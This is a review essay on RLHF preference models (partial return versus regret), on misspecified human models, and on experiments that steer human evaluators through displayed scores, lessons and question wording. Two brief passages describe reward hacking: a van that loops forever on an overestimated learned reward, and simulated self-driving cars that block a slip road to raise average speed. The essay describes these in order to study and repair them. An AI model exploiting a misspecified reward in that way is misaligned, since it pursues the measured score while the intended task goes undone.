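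The delivery data also don't show how well people thought the van would drive after the clip ended. The fitted weights use the value of perfect play from the final cell, which people may not have been able to work out. Participants who imagined a merely competent driver would still have ranked most final cells in much the same order, because being near the destination is good for almost any van. Bootstrapped return might therefore fit the answers as well as regret does, or better.

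## What goes wrong when the learner assumes the wrong model, and can the algorithm be changed instead?

Most RLHF algorithms assume that people judge by partial return, although regret predicted people's answers in the delivery world better. Many of these algorithms still train agents that behave well. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain why by working out what such an algorithm learns if people answer by regret instead.

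### Advantage mistaken for reward

Partial return and regret both score a segment by adding up one number per step:

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} g(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$g$ stands for the reward under the partial return model and for the optimal advantage $A^*$ under the regret model. The algorithm fits $g$ to people's answers in the same way under either model. So if people answer by regret but the designer assumes partial return, the algorithm learns an estimate of the optimal advantage, and the designer trains an agent on it as if it were reward.

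On plain white road in the delivery world, every move has a true reward of −1. A move towards the destination has an advantage of 0, and a move away has an advantage of −2, because the van wastes one move and needs another to get back. The learned function therefore penalises driving along a road in one direction but not in the other. It describes what the person values poorly, but it is very good for choosing which way to drive.

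If the estimate is exact, the mistake doesn't change which policies are optimal:

1. The optimal advantage is never above zero, so no policy can earn a positive return.
2. Every state has at least one action with an advantage of zero, so a policy that always takes such actions earns zero, which is the best possible return.
3. Any other action lowers the return, so the best actions are the same as under the true rewards.

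This holds for any discount factor, because the best possible future is always worth zero.

The mistake can even speed up training. An agent rewarded with the advantage doesn't have to look ahead, because each reward already includes the long-term consequences of the move. Knox and colleagues tested this in 100 random grid worlds with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It learned faster from the advantage than from the true reward, even when they had estimated the advantage from 100,000 simulated answers. But they had tuned Q-learning's settings on learned advantage functions, which may have exaggerated the difference.

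### When the van never arrives

In practice, the estimate is never exact, and one kind of error is very harmful. The problem with added constants applies to $g$ too, so we can't tell from the answers whether the best action in a state should score 0, 0.1 or −0.1.

Suppose all the estimates are 0.1 too high. Moves back and forth between two neighbouring coins involve no regret, but each move now scores 0.1, so the van can earn an unlimited total by never arriving. In tasks where the agent should carry on indefinitely, estimates that are 0.1 too low give it a reason to end the episode.

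Knox and colleagues therefore looked at *loops*, sequences of moves that start and end in the same state. If the learned function adds up to a positive total over the best loop, an agent that treats the function as reward will never finish. If the total is negative, the agent will finish because that is the only way to stop losing reward. They compared this agent with one that takes the move with the highest learned advantage, in 1,080 runs across 90 small worlds. The two did equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent would do better. But no world had more than ten cells, and the researchers can't yet explain what determines the sign, so a designer can't assume the sign will be the right one.

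A partial remedy is to include segments that continue past the end of an episode, where every further step has a reward of zero. Adding similar pairs of segments made partial return work in the delivery data. In 30 larger worlds, these segments moved the highest learned score in each state closer to zero, but not all the way. Knox and colleagues warn that the agent may still be biased towards finishing the episode or carrying on.

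### Taking the best-looking move

If the learned function is an advantage, it is simpler to take the highest-scoring action in each state, as the second agent did. This *greedy* rule needs no further reinforcement learning, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change its choices.

The greedy rule depends on people answering by regret. If they answer by partial return, the learned function is the reward, and a greedy van will take a coin now even if that means a long detour later. An algorithm that assumes partial return is safer in this respect because it can work reasonably well whichever model people follow.

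People seem to follow neither model exactly. In the delivery data, they corrected for the van's starting position only about half as much as regret requires. Suppose people judged single moves with the weights that best fit that data (−0.53 for the start value, 1 for the reward and 0.94 for the end value). A van next to both the destination and a house has a state value of 50. Driving into the destination scores 50 − 26.5 = 23.5. Driving into the house, which leaves the van where it is, scores −1 + 47 − 26.5 = 19.5. If these scores were used as rewards, the van would do best to drive into the house for ever. The greedy rule picks the destination, because the start value is the same for every move from a given cell, so it can't affect the choice. This is only an illustration, because the weights come from three-move segments and average over 50 people. But it suggests the reassuring result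 for regret may not extend to answers that are only close to regret.

The result also holds only if the learner is flexible enough to represent the advantage. In the 30 larger worlds, the learner had a separate entry for each action in each state. The learner in the delivery experiment had only six numbers to adjust, so it couldn't score the same white road differently in each direction. A drawback of learning the advantage is that it applies only to one map. If a road closes, the old scores still favour it, whereas a true reward function would let a computer plan a new route.

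### How wrong can a model of people be?

Confusing regret with partial return is one way a learner can model people wrongly. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked more generally whether a small error in the model of a person leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. They studied demonstrations, so their results apply to comparisons only by analogy.

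In the worst case, a small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred rewards. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles, it is possible to construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose rewards are far from the inferred ones. This person's behaviour differs from the model only in a tiny range around the actions in the data. For example, someone with unusual values might be strongly drawn to the precise steering angle in the recording. Those values would then explain the recording best, but a learner unaware of the quirk would never infer them.

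Hong and colleagues consider such people contrived, and they prove a more hopeful result for behaviour that depends smoothly on rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\hat\theta - \theta\rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

Here, $\theta$ stands for the numbers that define the true reward function, $\hat\theta$ for the inferred ones, and $D$ for the average difference between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions (measured by KL divergence). The constant $c$ is larger when behaviour reveals more about rewards. Halving $D$ halves the limit on the expected squared error in the rewards. The smoothness condition roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further won't make the action more likely again. The researchers found a simple navigation task that violates this condition.

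They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect piloting towards an imitation of these players, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate. This is encouraging, but the learner had only one number to infer, and the researchers moved the model straight towards the truth, while designers don't usually know which direction that is.

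Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object to measuring error by the squared difference between two reward functions, because this can be tiny even when the functions rank all policies in opposite orders. Using a measure based on how reward functions rank policies, they prove that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

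This can happen because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ never changes what a person should do, whatever function $\Phi$ is. The learner therefore can't infer from behaviour whether the person's rewards include such a term. If it assumes a slightly different factor, $\gamma'$, the term no longer fully cancels, leaving $(\gamma - \gamma')\Phi(s')$. However close the two factors are, a large enough $\Phi$ makes this remainder outweigh the rest of the reward. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors about how the task works, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that either kind of error can lead to the wrong optimal policies.

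These are worst-case results over all possible reward functions, and Skalse and Abate accept that ruling some out in advance might help. Their results are compatible with the hopeful one, because small errors may usually be harmless even if a designer can't guarantee it without assuming something about the person's rewards or behaviour.

Regret seems to have the same weakness, because adding such a term doesn't change the optimal advantage either. A learner that infers rewards from regret could therefore go badly wrong if its discount factor or map is slightly inaccurate. A learner that assumes partial return doesn't need a map to fit the answers, a benefit that the theory of identifiability doesn't cover.

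Wrong assumptions about people can also cause large errors. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, mistaking a biased person for a merely noisy one did far more harm than the differences between one bias and another. For example, if a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a bigger one further away, a learner that assumes they are merely noisy concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

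### Describing people better

The obvious response is to build a more realistic preference model. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, question two assumptions behind partial return: that the reward for a step depends only on what happens at that step, and that every step counts equally. People watch a clip in order, so earlier events can affect how they judge later ones, and striking moments may count for more than dull ones. Their score is

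$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t} w_t\, \hat r_t$$

where $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, learns both from people's answers. Partial return is the special case in which every weight is 1 and $\hat r_t$ ignores the past.

Using the same human answers, the researchers trained agents with this model and with the standard one. They also trained agents on each task's own reward function. The table gives average scores over four datasets for each kind of task:

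| Task | Task's own reward | Standard model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a maze | 58.79 | 20.16 | 49.35 |
| Walking and hopping | 84.37 | 62.43 | 83.72 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 78.56 | 72.81 | 74.66 |

The gains in the first two rows are large, though much of the second gain comes from one hopping dataset, on which the standard model scored 11.56 and the new one 84.54. The results don't show that people judge by weighted sums, because a more flexible network can fit answers better for many reasons. If people judge by regret, for example, the network may be learning a better estimate of the advantage. The agent also trains on $\hat r_t$ without the weights, so they affect its behaviour only by influencing the learned rewards.

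This approach makes the reward function more complicated and harder to inspect, because the reward for a move now depends on what came before. Also, nobody has proved that unlimited answers would reveal the optimal policy.

### Learning a policy directly

A designer who thinks people judge by regret can instead build the algorithm around regret. Earlier attempts relied on repeated planning, and nobody had made them work beyond simple grid worlds. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids the planning by not learning a reward function.

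They use a version of reinforcement learning that rewards the agent for keeping its behaviour somewhat random as well as for doing the task. In that setting, the optimal policy and the optimal advantage determine each other:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much randomness is worth. The algorithm can therefore replace each advantage in the preference model with the logarithm of a probability from the policy. Without discounting, a segment's score becomes

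$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

which measures how likely the policy would be to make the moves in the clip.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the current policy gives the two moves in the first clip probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and those in the second 0.2 and 0.5. The products are 0.30 for the first clip and 0.10 for the second, so the model predicts that 75 people in 100 will prefer the first. If a person prefers the first clip, training makes its moves more likely relative to those in the second. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, and the policy can be used as soon as training ends.

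This also removes the problem with added constants. The probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to 1, so the algorithm can't raise every score at once.

Hejna and colleagues prove that, with unlimited answers from people who follow this version of regret, the algorithm finds the optimal policy. On simulated robot tasks, it matched methods that use reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times faster and using a quarter as many parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it beat those methods on five of six tasks.

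But the theorem's version of regret differs slightly from the one defined earlier. If a van has two equally good moves, the policy gives each a probability of 0.5, so each scores −0.69 when $\alpha$ is 1. If a van has only one good move, that move can score close to zero. Ordinary regret is zero for a good move by either van. The difference shrinks as $\alpha$ gets smaller, but people are unlikely to mark a van down for having more good options.

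With limited data, many policies can fit the answers equally well, including some that often make moves nobody has judged. A practical version therefore has to discourage such moves. The method also produces no reward function for the designer to inspect or to reuse when the task changes, and it gives no protection if people don't judge by regret.

### Showing whole trajectories

Another way to avoid choosing a model is to ask only questions on which the models agree. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) does this by comparing whole trajectories instead of short segments. The models agree about two trajectories that share a start state and an end state, as long as chance plays no part.

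Their algorithm starts with a human-written reward function and uses comparisons to correct it. In one task, the written reward favours a high average speed on a motorway, so self-driving cars learn to block the slip road to keep other traffic out. The algorithm compares the agent's behaviour under the current reward function with that of a reference policy. When the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the algorithm tends to lower the reward of the worse trajectory.

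The main drawback is that each answer gives less information about any particular step. A trajectory in the motorway task has 300 steps, and one in a task about giving insulin to a diabetic patient has 5,760. An answer shows which trajectory was better, but the learner has to work out which steps made the difference. The researchers suspect that this explains some of the noise in their results. Starting from a written reward function presumably helps, because the learner then only has to find the mistakes in that function.

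In all four of their tasks, the algorithm matched or beat the alternatives by the end of training. But a computer generated every answer by adding up the true rewards, and the researchers didn't test whole trajectories against short segments, so the case for whole trajectories depends on the argument that the models agree. They acknowledge that it's unclear whether people would judge whole trajectories by regret. People might also remember only the most striking moments of a long recording, which is the sort of behaviour *Preference Transformer* tries to capture. Longer recordings also wouldn't show whether someone is rewarding a good decision or a lucky outcome.

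### Why change people anyway?

In their work on influencing people, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that improving the preference model will always leave some gap between the model and people's answers, because people differ and many of the things that affect their answers are hard to model. They want to close the rest of the gap by bringing people's answers closer to the model. The hopeful result about demonstrations supports this in principle, because its limit depends on the distance between the person and the model, and moving either one closer to the other reduces that distance.

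Their other reason is that learning with a less realistic model may take less computation. If people could reliably follow partial return, a designer could learn rewards from short clips without repeated planning. But even if people followed it perfectly, the designer would still need segments that continue past the end of an episode.

Changing how people judge can also be combined with the other approaches. Contrastive preference learning, for example, relies on the assumption that people judge by regret, and training them to do so should make that assumption more accurate. However, a designer has to write a new algorithm only once but may have to train every new evaluator, and the extra effort of following a rule could mean that each evaluator has time for fewer answers.

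## Can people be moved by showing them the numbers or teaching them the rule?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested both approaches in three experiments. In one, they displayed each clip's score on the screen while people chose. In another, they taught people to judge clips by a particular rule. In a third, they taught the rule in the delivery world and then asked people to judge clips from an unfamiliar game. In each experiment, they steered one group towards partial return and another towards regret, and left a control group unsteered. None of these tasks involved chance, so steering people towards regret also steered them towards change in expected return.

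The researchers measured two outcomes. The first, conformance, is how well the target preference model, given the true rewards, predicts people's answers. They measured it with the usual loss and by counting how often people gave the answer that a noiseless version of the model would give. The second is the quality of the reward function that a learner recovers from the answers when it assumes the target model. They measured this as Knox and colleagues did, by counting how often rewards learned from random parts of each dataset led to near-optimal behaviour.

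| Experiment | Target model | Agreement, control group | Agreement, steered group | Learned rewards compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores displayed | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Scores displayed | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Rule taught, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Rule taught, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Rule taught, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
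| Rule taught, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |

The last column is based on the researchers' reading of their graphs, without a statistical test. In two rows, the quality of the rewards doesn't match how closely people followed the rule they were taught. People who learned partial return followed it much more closely, but their answers led to worse rewards. Answers from people who learned regret and then moved to a new game led to better rewards, even though these people followed regret no more closely than the control group did.

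### Scores on the screen

The displayed-score experiment used the same map and recruitment method as Knox and colleagues. After exclusions, 39 people saw each clip's partial return, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. Each person answered "Which shows better behavior?" for 35 to 50 pairs of clips.

The partial return display showed a "score" and its components. The regret display showed the best possible score from the start, the best possible score given the moves so far, and the difference between them, labelled "opportunity cost". In the earlier example, one van makes two cells of progress and the other drives away over two coins. The partial return display would show scores of −2 and 0 respectively, and the regret display would show opportunity costs of 0 and 1. Someone going by the numbers would therefore choose the coins with the partial return display and the progress with the regret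 display.

Nobody told people to use the numbers. All three groups, including the control group, had seen them during their practice drives, so the experiment tests the effect of seeing a number while choosing. Both displays raised conformance (p < 0.01), although about a quarter of the answers still disagreed with the number on the screen. Learned rewards improved at nearly every dataset size, but with the largest datasets the partial return group only matched the control group.

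This is a proof of concept because calculating either number requires the true reward function, and a designer who had that function wouldn't need human feedback. A designer could instead display estimates from a partly learned reward function, but people who trusted those estimates might give feedback that repeats the function's errors.

The groups also judged different mixes of pairs. The researchers collected answers in two stages, and in the second stage, one clip in every pair ended early. These pairs make up 46% of the partial return group's data and 41% of the regret group's, but 21% of the control group's. The figures of 39, 43 and 42 people seem to cover only the first stage, with another 25, 22 and 8 people in the second. If pairs with a clip that ends early are easy to judge, the steered groups had an easier task.

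The mix of pairs can't explain the whole rise in agreement. Even if the control group had agreed with partial return on every pair in which a clip ended early, giving it the steered group's mix would raise its agreement only from 48.6% to 65%, well short of 75.3%. The same calculation for regret gives 67%, against an actual 75.8%. The mix is a bigger problem for the learned rewards, because a learner that assumes partial return needs pairs in which a clip ended early to rule out added constants. Some of the improvement in the table's first row may therefore come from the pairs rather than the display.

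### The lesson

In the second experiment, the researchers stopped showing people the numbers and taught them to work the numbers out. They recruited through Prolific, another online marketplace, until each group had ten people who passed the test on the rules. Each group judged the same 500 pairs, 50 per person. Both clips in a pair started in the same cell.

The regret group's lesson had these steps:

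1. People drove the van on practice maps while the screen showed the "score so far", which is partial return.
2. They learned about the "biggest possible score increase", which is the value of the cell the van has reached. Adding it to the score so far gives the "biggest possible final score".
3. They calculated the increase and the final score for three clips each and got feedback.
4. They judged six pairs of clips without any guidance.
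5. The researchers told them to choose the clip with the biggest possible final score and took them through an example. They then judged six more pairs, and after each one they found out whether they were right and why.
6. They learned what *not* to do, such as choosing a path merely because it has the higher score so far, and judged a last six pairs with feedback.

The partial return group had a shorter version without the second step. Its members learned to choose the van with the higher score so far, and were given the opposite warning, not to choose a van because it might score more later. Both groups practised on the same pairs, including some for which the two rules give different answers.

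In the coin example, the highest possible final score is 46 for the van that makes progress and 45 for the van that collects coins, so the regret group should choose the van that makes progress. The partial return group should choose the one that collects coins.

This lesson teaches the change-in-expected-return rule, which matches regret here only because the task involves no chance. In a task with lottery tickets, people following that rule would choose the winning ticket. Teaching regret for such tasks would need a different and probably harder lesson.

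After the lesson, people judged clips on a new map with no scores on the screen and no feedback. The judgements of the regret and partial return groups each matched the rule they had been taught more closely than the control group's did (p < 0.01). The control group also answered "can't tell" more often, for 27 of its 500 pairs, compared with 9 in the regret group and 3 in the partial return group.

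The control group already agreed with regret on 68.8% of pairs, so the regret lesson added less than 7 percentage points, compared with nearly 22 for the partial return lesson. This fits the earlier finding that people lean towards regret when nobody steers them.

### Good pupils, bad rewards

People who learned partial return followed it, yet a learning algorithm that assumed partial return often failed to recover rewards that led to good driving. The cause seems to be the choice of pairs. In the displayed-score experiment, the researchers had picked the pairs by hand, as Knox and colleagues did. In this experiment, they generated nearly all the clips from random moves, which is closer to how designers collect answers in practice. Only 72 of the 500 pairs had one clip that ended early. In the other 428, both clips had the same number of moves, so the answers couldn't rule out a constant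 added to the reward for every move.

To test this explanation, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 pairs in which one van reaches the destination in fewer than three moves and the other is still driving after three. A computer labelled the preferred van in each pair by partial return, using the true rewards. A learner that assumed partial return then found near-optimal behaviour more often at every dataset size. One that assumed regret did about as well as before, as expected.

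The researchers conclude that the missing pairs at least partly explain the failure, which seems right. The extra answers were all correct, and people might not have done so well, though anyone who had just learned to add up scores would probably get few of them wrong. A designer who wants to teach partial return therefore also has to choose the pairs carefully, because even correct answers to a poorly chosen set can leave the rewards undetermined.

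Why the other groups' answers suited this learner better is less clear. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that it learned good rewards from the *regret* group's answers. They suggest that it may have learned the optimal advantage instead of the reward, and using the advantage as a reward is often harmless. That explanation fits poorly here because the learner had too few adjustable parameters to represent the advantage, as did the one Knox and colleagues used on their delivery data. The researchers leave the question to future work.

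### From vans to spaceships

A designer who doesn't know the rewards for a task can't practically teach people a rule on that task, because giving feedback during the lesson requires correct answers. The designer could instead teach the rule in a toy world and hope that people apply it to the real task. The third experiment tested this with ten people per group. Everyone learned about the delivery world, where the steered groups got the same lessons as before, and then about a game in which a spaceship tries to reach the Earth. The control group wasn't taught a rule.

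The new game has different scoring. Reaching the Earth still adds 50 to the score, but the worst ending subtracts 100. An ordinary move subtracts 5, and a move through an asteroid field subtracts 15. A gold nugget adds 3, and a piece of space junk subtracts 1.

The lesson on partial return carried over to this game. Agreement with partial return was 86.3% after it, compared with 60.0% in the control group, and the loss was also lower (p < 0.01). The lesson on regret did not carry over, as agreement was barely different from the control group's and the loss was slightly higher.

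Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning the harder rule and then a second game tired people out. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), the regret group rated the difficulty of focusing at 2.4 on average and the partial return group at 1.2 (p < 0.05). The regret group also gave lower ratings of its own ability to work out the score. Neither difference was significant when people stayed in the delivery world.

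An average of 2.4 is still near the easy end of the scale, so tiredness may not be the best explanation. The two rules also differ in how much people have to work out again in a new game. Adding up a clip's rewards works the same way whatever the rewards are. Judging by regret requires finding the best route again, and habits from the old game can mislead people, so they could remember the rule perfectly and still misjudge the route. In the delivery world, driving around a single brick cell on white road takes two extra moves and is never worthwhile, because three white cells cost 3 and one brick cell costs 2. In space, going around a single asteroid cell breaks even, because either route costs 15.

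The researchers' other explanation is that there was little room for improvement. The control group's loss under regret was already low, and it was lower than the partial return group's loss under partial return after the lesson. The researchers take this to mean that people were closer to regret without any lesson than to partial return with one.

The agreement figures suggest the opposite of the losses, at 72.9% for regret without a lesson and 86.3% for partial return with one. Part of the discrepancy may come from how the paper calculated the loss, which was to try a fixed list of reward scales and keep the best. The paper describes the list as reaching about 1, but its formula stops at about 0.1. At that scale, the model gives a clip that leads by 5 points only a 62% chance of being preferred, so even someone who followed partial return perfectly would have a loss of 0.47 on that pair.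 If the formula is right, comparing the two models' losses is weak evidence of which one people followed more closely.

The regret group's answers still led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the control group's, even though conformance didn't improve. Conformance counts every pair equally, but a learner learns far more from some pairs than others. The lesson might have helped people with those pairs and made them worse at the rest. The difference might also be chance, because each curve comes from the answers of ten people, and splitting them up ten times doesn't make the sample any larger.

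### Did people only learn the rewards better?

Teaching people about scores also gives them extra practice with the list of rewards. Someone who remembers better that brick lowers the score by 2 will give answers that fit the true rewards better, whichever rule they follow. The trained groups had much more practice, since people who didn't have to learn a rule finished the study in about half the time.

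Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider this worry in an appendix and think the effect is small, partly because everyone had passed a test of the rules. Also, if one lesson had just taught the rewards better, that group's answers should have had the lowest loss under both models. Instead, each model best fitted the answers of the group that had been taught it.

This argument works well for partial return, because in the delivery world the group that learned partial return fitted the regret model worse than the control group did, and a better memory for prices wouldn't cause that. It works less well for regret. The group that learned regret had a lower loss than the control group under both models, as we would expect if its members had partly just learned the rewards better. A control group that spent the same time practising the price list would help to separate the effect of learning the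 rule from the effect of remembering the prices.

The groups that got the lesson were also asked a different question from the control group. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group was asked which path had the highest score so far, and the regret group was asked which path had the highest possible final score. The results therefore combine the effects of the lesson and the question. Changing only the question had a smaller effect in a separate experiment, but those questions didn't refer to a quantity that people had just learned to calculate.

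Exclusions were uneven too. In the delivery world, the researchers dropped 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial return group and only 1 of 11 from the regret group, and replaced them until each group had ten. A gap as large as the one between the regret group and either of the others would arise by chance about one time in 20. If the lessons made no difference to who passed the test, the control group kept only the more careful half of its recruits while the regret group kept nearly everyone, which would make the regret lesson look less effective than it was. But people took the test after the lesson, so the regret lesson may have helped them pass, which again suggests that they learned something about the task as well as a rule. The researchers lost the exclusion records for the displayed-score experiment, so nobody can check whether its exclusions were even.

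### Ten people or five hundred answers?

The statistical tests treat each comparison as a separate piece of evidence. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report Wilcoxon statistics of 6,366 and 12,083 for the two lessons in the delivery world. With ten matched pairs of people, this statistic can't be higher than 55, so the tests must have counted comparisons. Counting this way assumes that one person's 50 answers are independent, but someone who misunderstands the lesson will probably get many of them wrong.

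If answers from the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, then 500 answers from ten people carry about as much information as

$$\frac{500}{1 + 49\rho}$$

independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces 500 to about 145. At that level, the rise in agreement with partial return in the delivery world would still be highly significant, but the rise for regret would have a p-value of about 0.2. The correlation of 0.05 is only an illustration, because the researchers don't report one. The displayed-score experiment has the same problem, but it had larger groups and larger effects for both models.

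Some of the p-values are also hard to reconcile with the percentages. The researchers report 0.0025 for the rise in agreement after the regret lesson, but the same test (Fisher's exact test) on their published percentages gives a value between 0.02 and 0.03, before adjusting for repeated answers. For the rise in partial return in the space game, from 60% to 86%, an appendix lists 0.049 and the summary table lists a value below 0.01. With roughly 500 answers per group, a rise that large should give a value far below either.

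They could have compared people instead. Each person in a trained group had a counterpart in the control group who judged the same 50 pairs, so the natural test is to count how many of the ten trained people agreed with the rule more often than their counterparts did. If all ten did, the p-value would be 0.002, and if nine did, it would be 0.02. Even a small group can therefore give a convincing result if the effect is consistent. But the researchers sized the experiment by calculating how many comparisons they needed to detect the effect of the displayed scores, which doesn't tell us how many people they needed to detect the effect of a lesson.

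There is good evidence that people can learn to follow partial return. The effect was large in both games, and a better understanding of the rewards can't explain all of it. The evidence that people can learn to follow regret more closely than they already do is much weaker, with a small rise in one game and none in the other.

### Would the training last?

People in these experiments used the rule right after learning it, but a company that pays people to judge behaviour would want the lesson to last for weeks. The closest evidence on how long such lessons last comes from *debiasing* training, which teaches people to avoid common errors of judgement.

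Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, trained people in a single session with either a computer game of about an hour or a half-hour video. In the first experiment, 243 people learned about three biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. The game cut biased answers by 46% immediately, and the reduction was still 35% two months later. In the second experiment, on three other biases, the game's effect was 32% immediately and 24% after three months. The videos had smaller immediate effects, 19% in the first experiment and 26% in the second, but these also lasted.

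Like the delivery lesson, and unlike the video, the game gave people practice and personal feedback. Two months later, people who had played it still showed 0.65 standard deviations less confirmation bias on types of problem that the game hadn't covered. But both groups in each experiment had some training, so part of the improvement could come from taking a similar test again.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether the same game affected decisions when nothing reminded people of it. As part of an ordinary course, business students solved a case about whether to enter a car race despite a risk of engine failure. The data showed that they should withdraw. Of those who had already played the game, on average 18 days earlier, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of those who hadn't. The abstract says trained students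 were 29% less likely to choose wrongly, but these figures give 19%. Students picked their own training sessions, so assignment wasn't random, but the effect remained when the comparison was limited to those who trained within a day before or after the case.

Few studies have tested whether such effects last. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only 12 that adequately tested whether the effects of training remained after at least two weeks, and only one of these tested whether they carried over to different tasks. Later work is fairly encouraging. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* reports that high school students who had learned to avoid seeing causes where there were none still did better six months later, on a task with a different set-up and content. Bishop et al. (2026), in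 *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, found that training reduced most of the biases it targeted by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and that the reductions lasted up to 16 months, but the training took a whole semester.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) combined 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. According to the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), the work shows that training can reverse erroneous thinking.

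The effects of other kinds of training have faded quickly. *Performance-related feedback as a strategy to overcome spontaneous occupational stereotypes* describes a comparison of 17 ways to reduce implicit racial prejudice. Nine worked at first, but none still had an effect several hours to several days later.

A rule like partial return seems closer to the skills in the debiasing studies than to implicit prejudice, since people can state it and apply it on purpose. But debiasing helps people avoid what they would recognise as mistakes, whereas the partial return lesson teaches them to ignore where the van is heading, which they normally care about, so they might need regular reminders. The question on the screen could remind them, because it names the score they should compare.

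Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training people's intuition for regret instead of teaching them to calculate it, since people already lean towards regret without calculating anything. *Adieu Bias*, which tested intuition training among French speakers, concludes that people also need an explanation of how to reach the right answer, citing earlier work in which telling people only whether they were right or wrong did little for their accuracy. A quicker regret lesson might therefore drop the sums but should probably keep the explanations that followed each practice pair.

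## Can the wording of the question, or a fact about the agent, change the answers?

A lesson takes time, and it works only if people can learn to calculate the score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore also tried a much easier method, changing only the question on the screen. Dandekar and colleagues kept the question the same and tried to change what people believed about the agent by first showing them a video of it.

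### Three ways to ask

In the first wording experiment, three groups of nine people learned the rules of the delivery world but had no lesson on how to judge clips. Each person then compared 50 pairs of clips from the set used in the lesson experiment. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The group steered towards partial return answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the group steered towards regret answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

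In the earlier example with two coins, the van that collects the coins has the better immediate outcomes, while the van that drives towards the destination reflects better decision-making. Someone who takes the questions literally should therefore answer them differently, even if they value the coins and arriving just as much as before.

The researchers chose the wordings by voting among themselves. They all proposed questions, the first author picked three for each model, and the group ranked them. Two of the three candidates for regret differed by a single word ("shows" or "reflects" better decision-making), and the third asked which path an expert would be more likely to take. The researchers don't report testing any of the questions on other people first.

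One losing candidate for partial return was "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?" This seems closer to the definition than the winner, because if the task ends, there is no future reward to consider. The winner's phrase "immediate outcomes" is vaguer, since a person could reasonably think that being two cells from the destination is an immediate outcome of driving towards it.

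The question about immediate outcomes had some effect. Agreement with partial return was 65.2%, compared with 54.8% in the control group (p = 0.016), and the loss was lower too (p < 0.05). The question about decision-making had no detectable effect. The loss under regret was slightly lower than the control group's (p = 0.69), but agreement with regret was also slightly lower, at 68.7% compared with 69.9%. The researchers' summary table incorrectly marks this change in agreement as a shift in the intended direction.

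Even the successful question moved people only part of the way. It raised agreement about half as much as the lesson on partial return, which had raised it by nearly 22 percentage points. The researchers plotted the answers against the change in the van's prospects and concluded that these prospects still influenced people in all three groups, including those asked about immediate outcomes.

### Nine people

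The statistical tests again count answers instead of people, and this matters even more here than it did for the lessons because each group has only nine people. If two of the nine followed the question about immediate outcomes exactly and the other seven ignored it, agreement would rise from 54.8% to about 65%, enough to account for the whole effect. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the p-value for the published percentages is about 0.09.

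Each group has nine members because the researchers couldn't find a tenth person for the regret group who passed the test of the rules. They stopped looking when they began to worry that the participant pool had changed. They excluded 33 of the 60 participants for failing the test or for preferring a clip in which the van hits a sheep: 11 of 20 in the control group, 9 of 18 in the partial return group and 13 of 22 in the regret group. These shares are similar, so the exclusions probably didn't favour any group. But rewording a question is attractive mainly because it takes little effort, and it takes more if a designer has to discard over half the people who answer.

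Judging by the researchers' graphs, both questions led to better learned rewards than the control question. The partial return result is puzzling because the lesson moved people further towards partial return on the same pairs but made the learned rewards worse, so a smaller move in the same direction shouldn't have improved them. For regret, the rewards improved even though people followed regret no more closely than the control group did. With so few people, the quality of the learned rewards may vary too much to show whether a wording works.

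### The same test with tunnels

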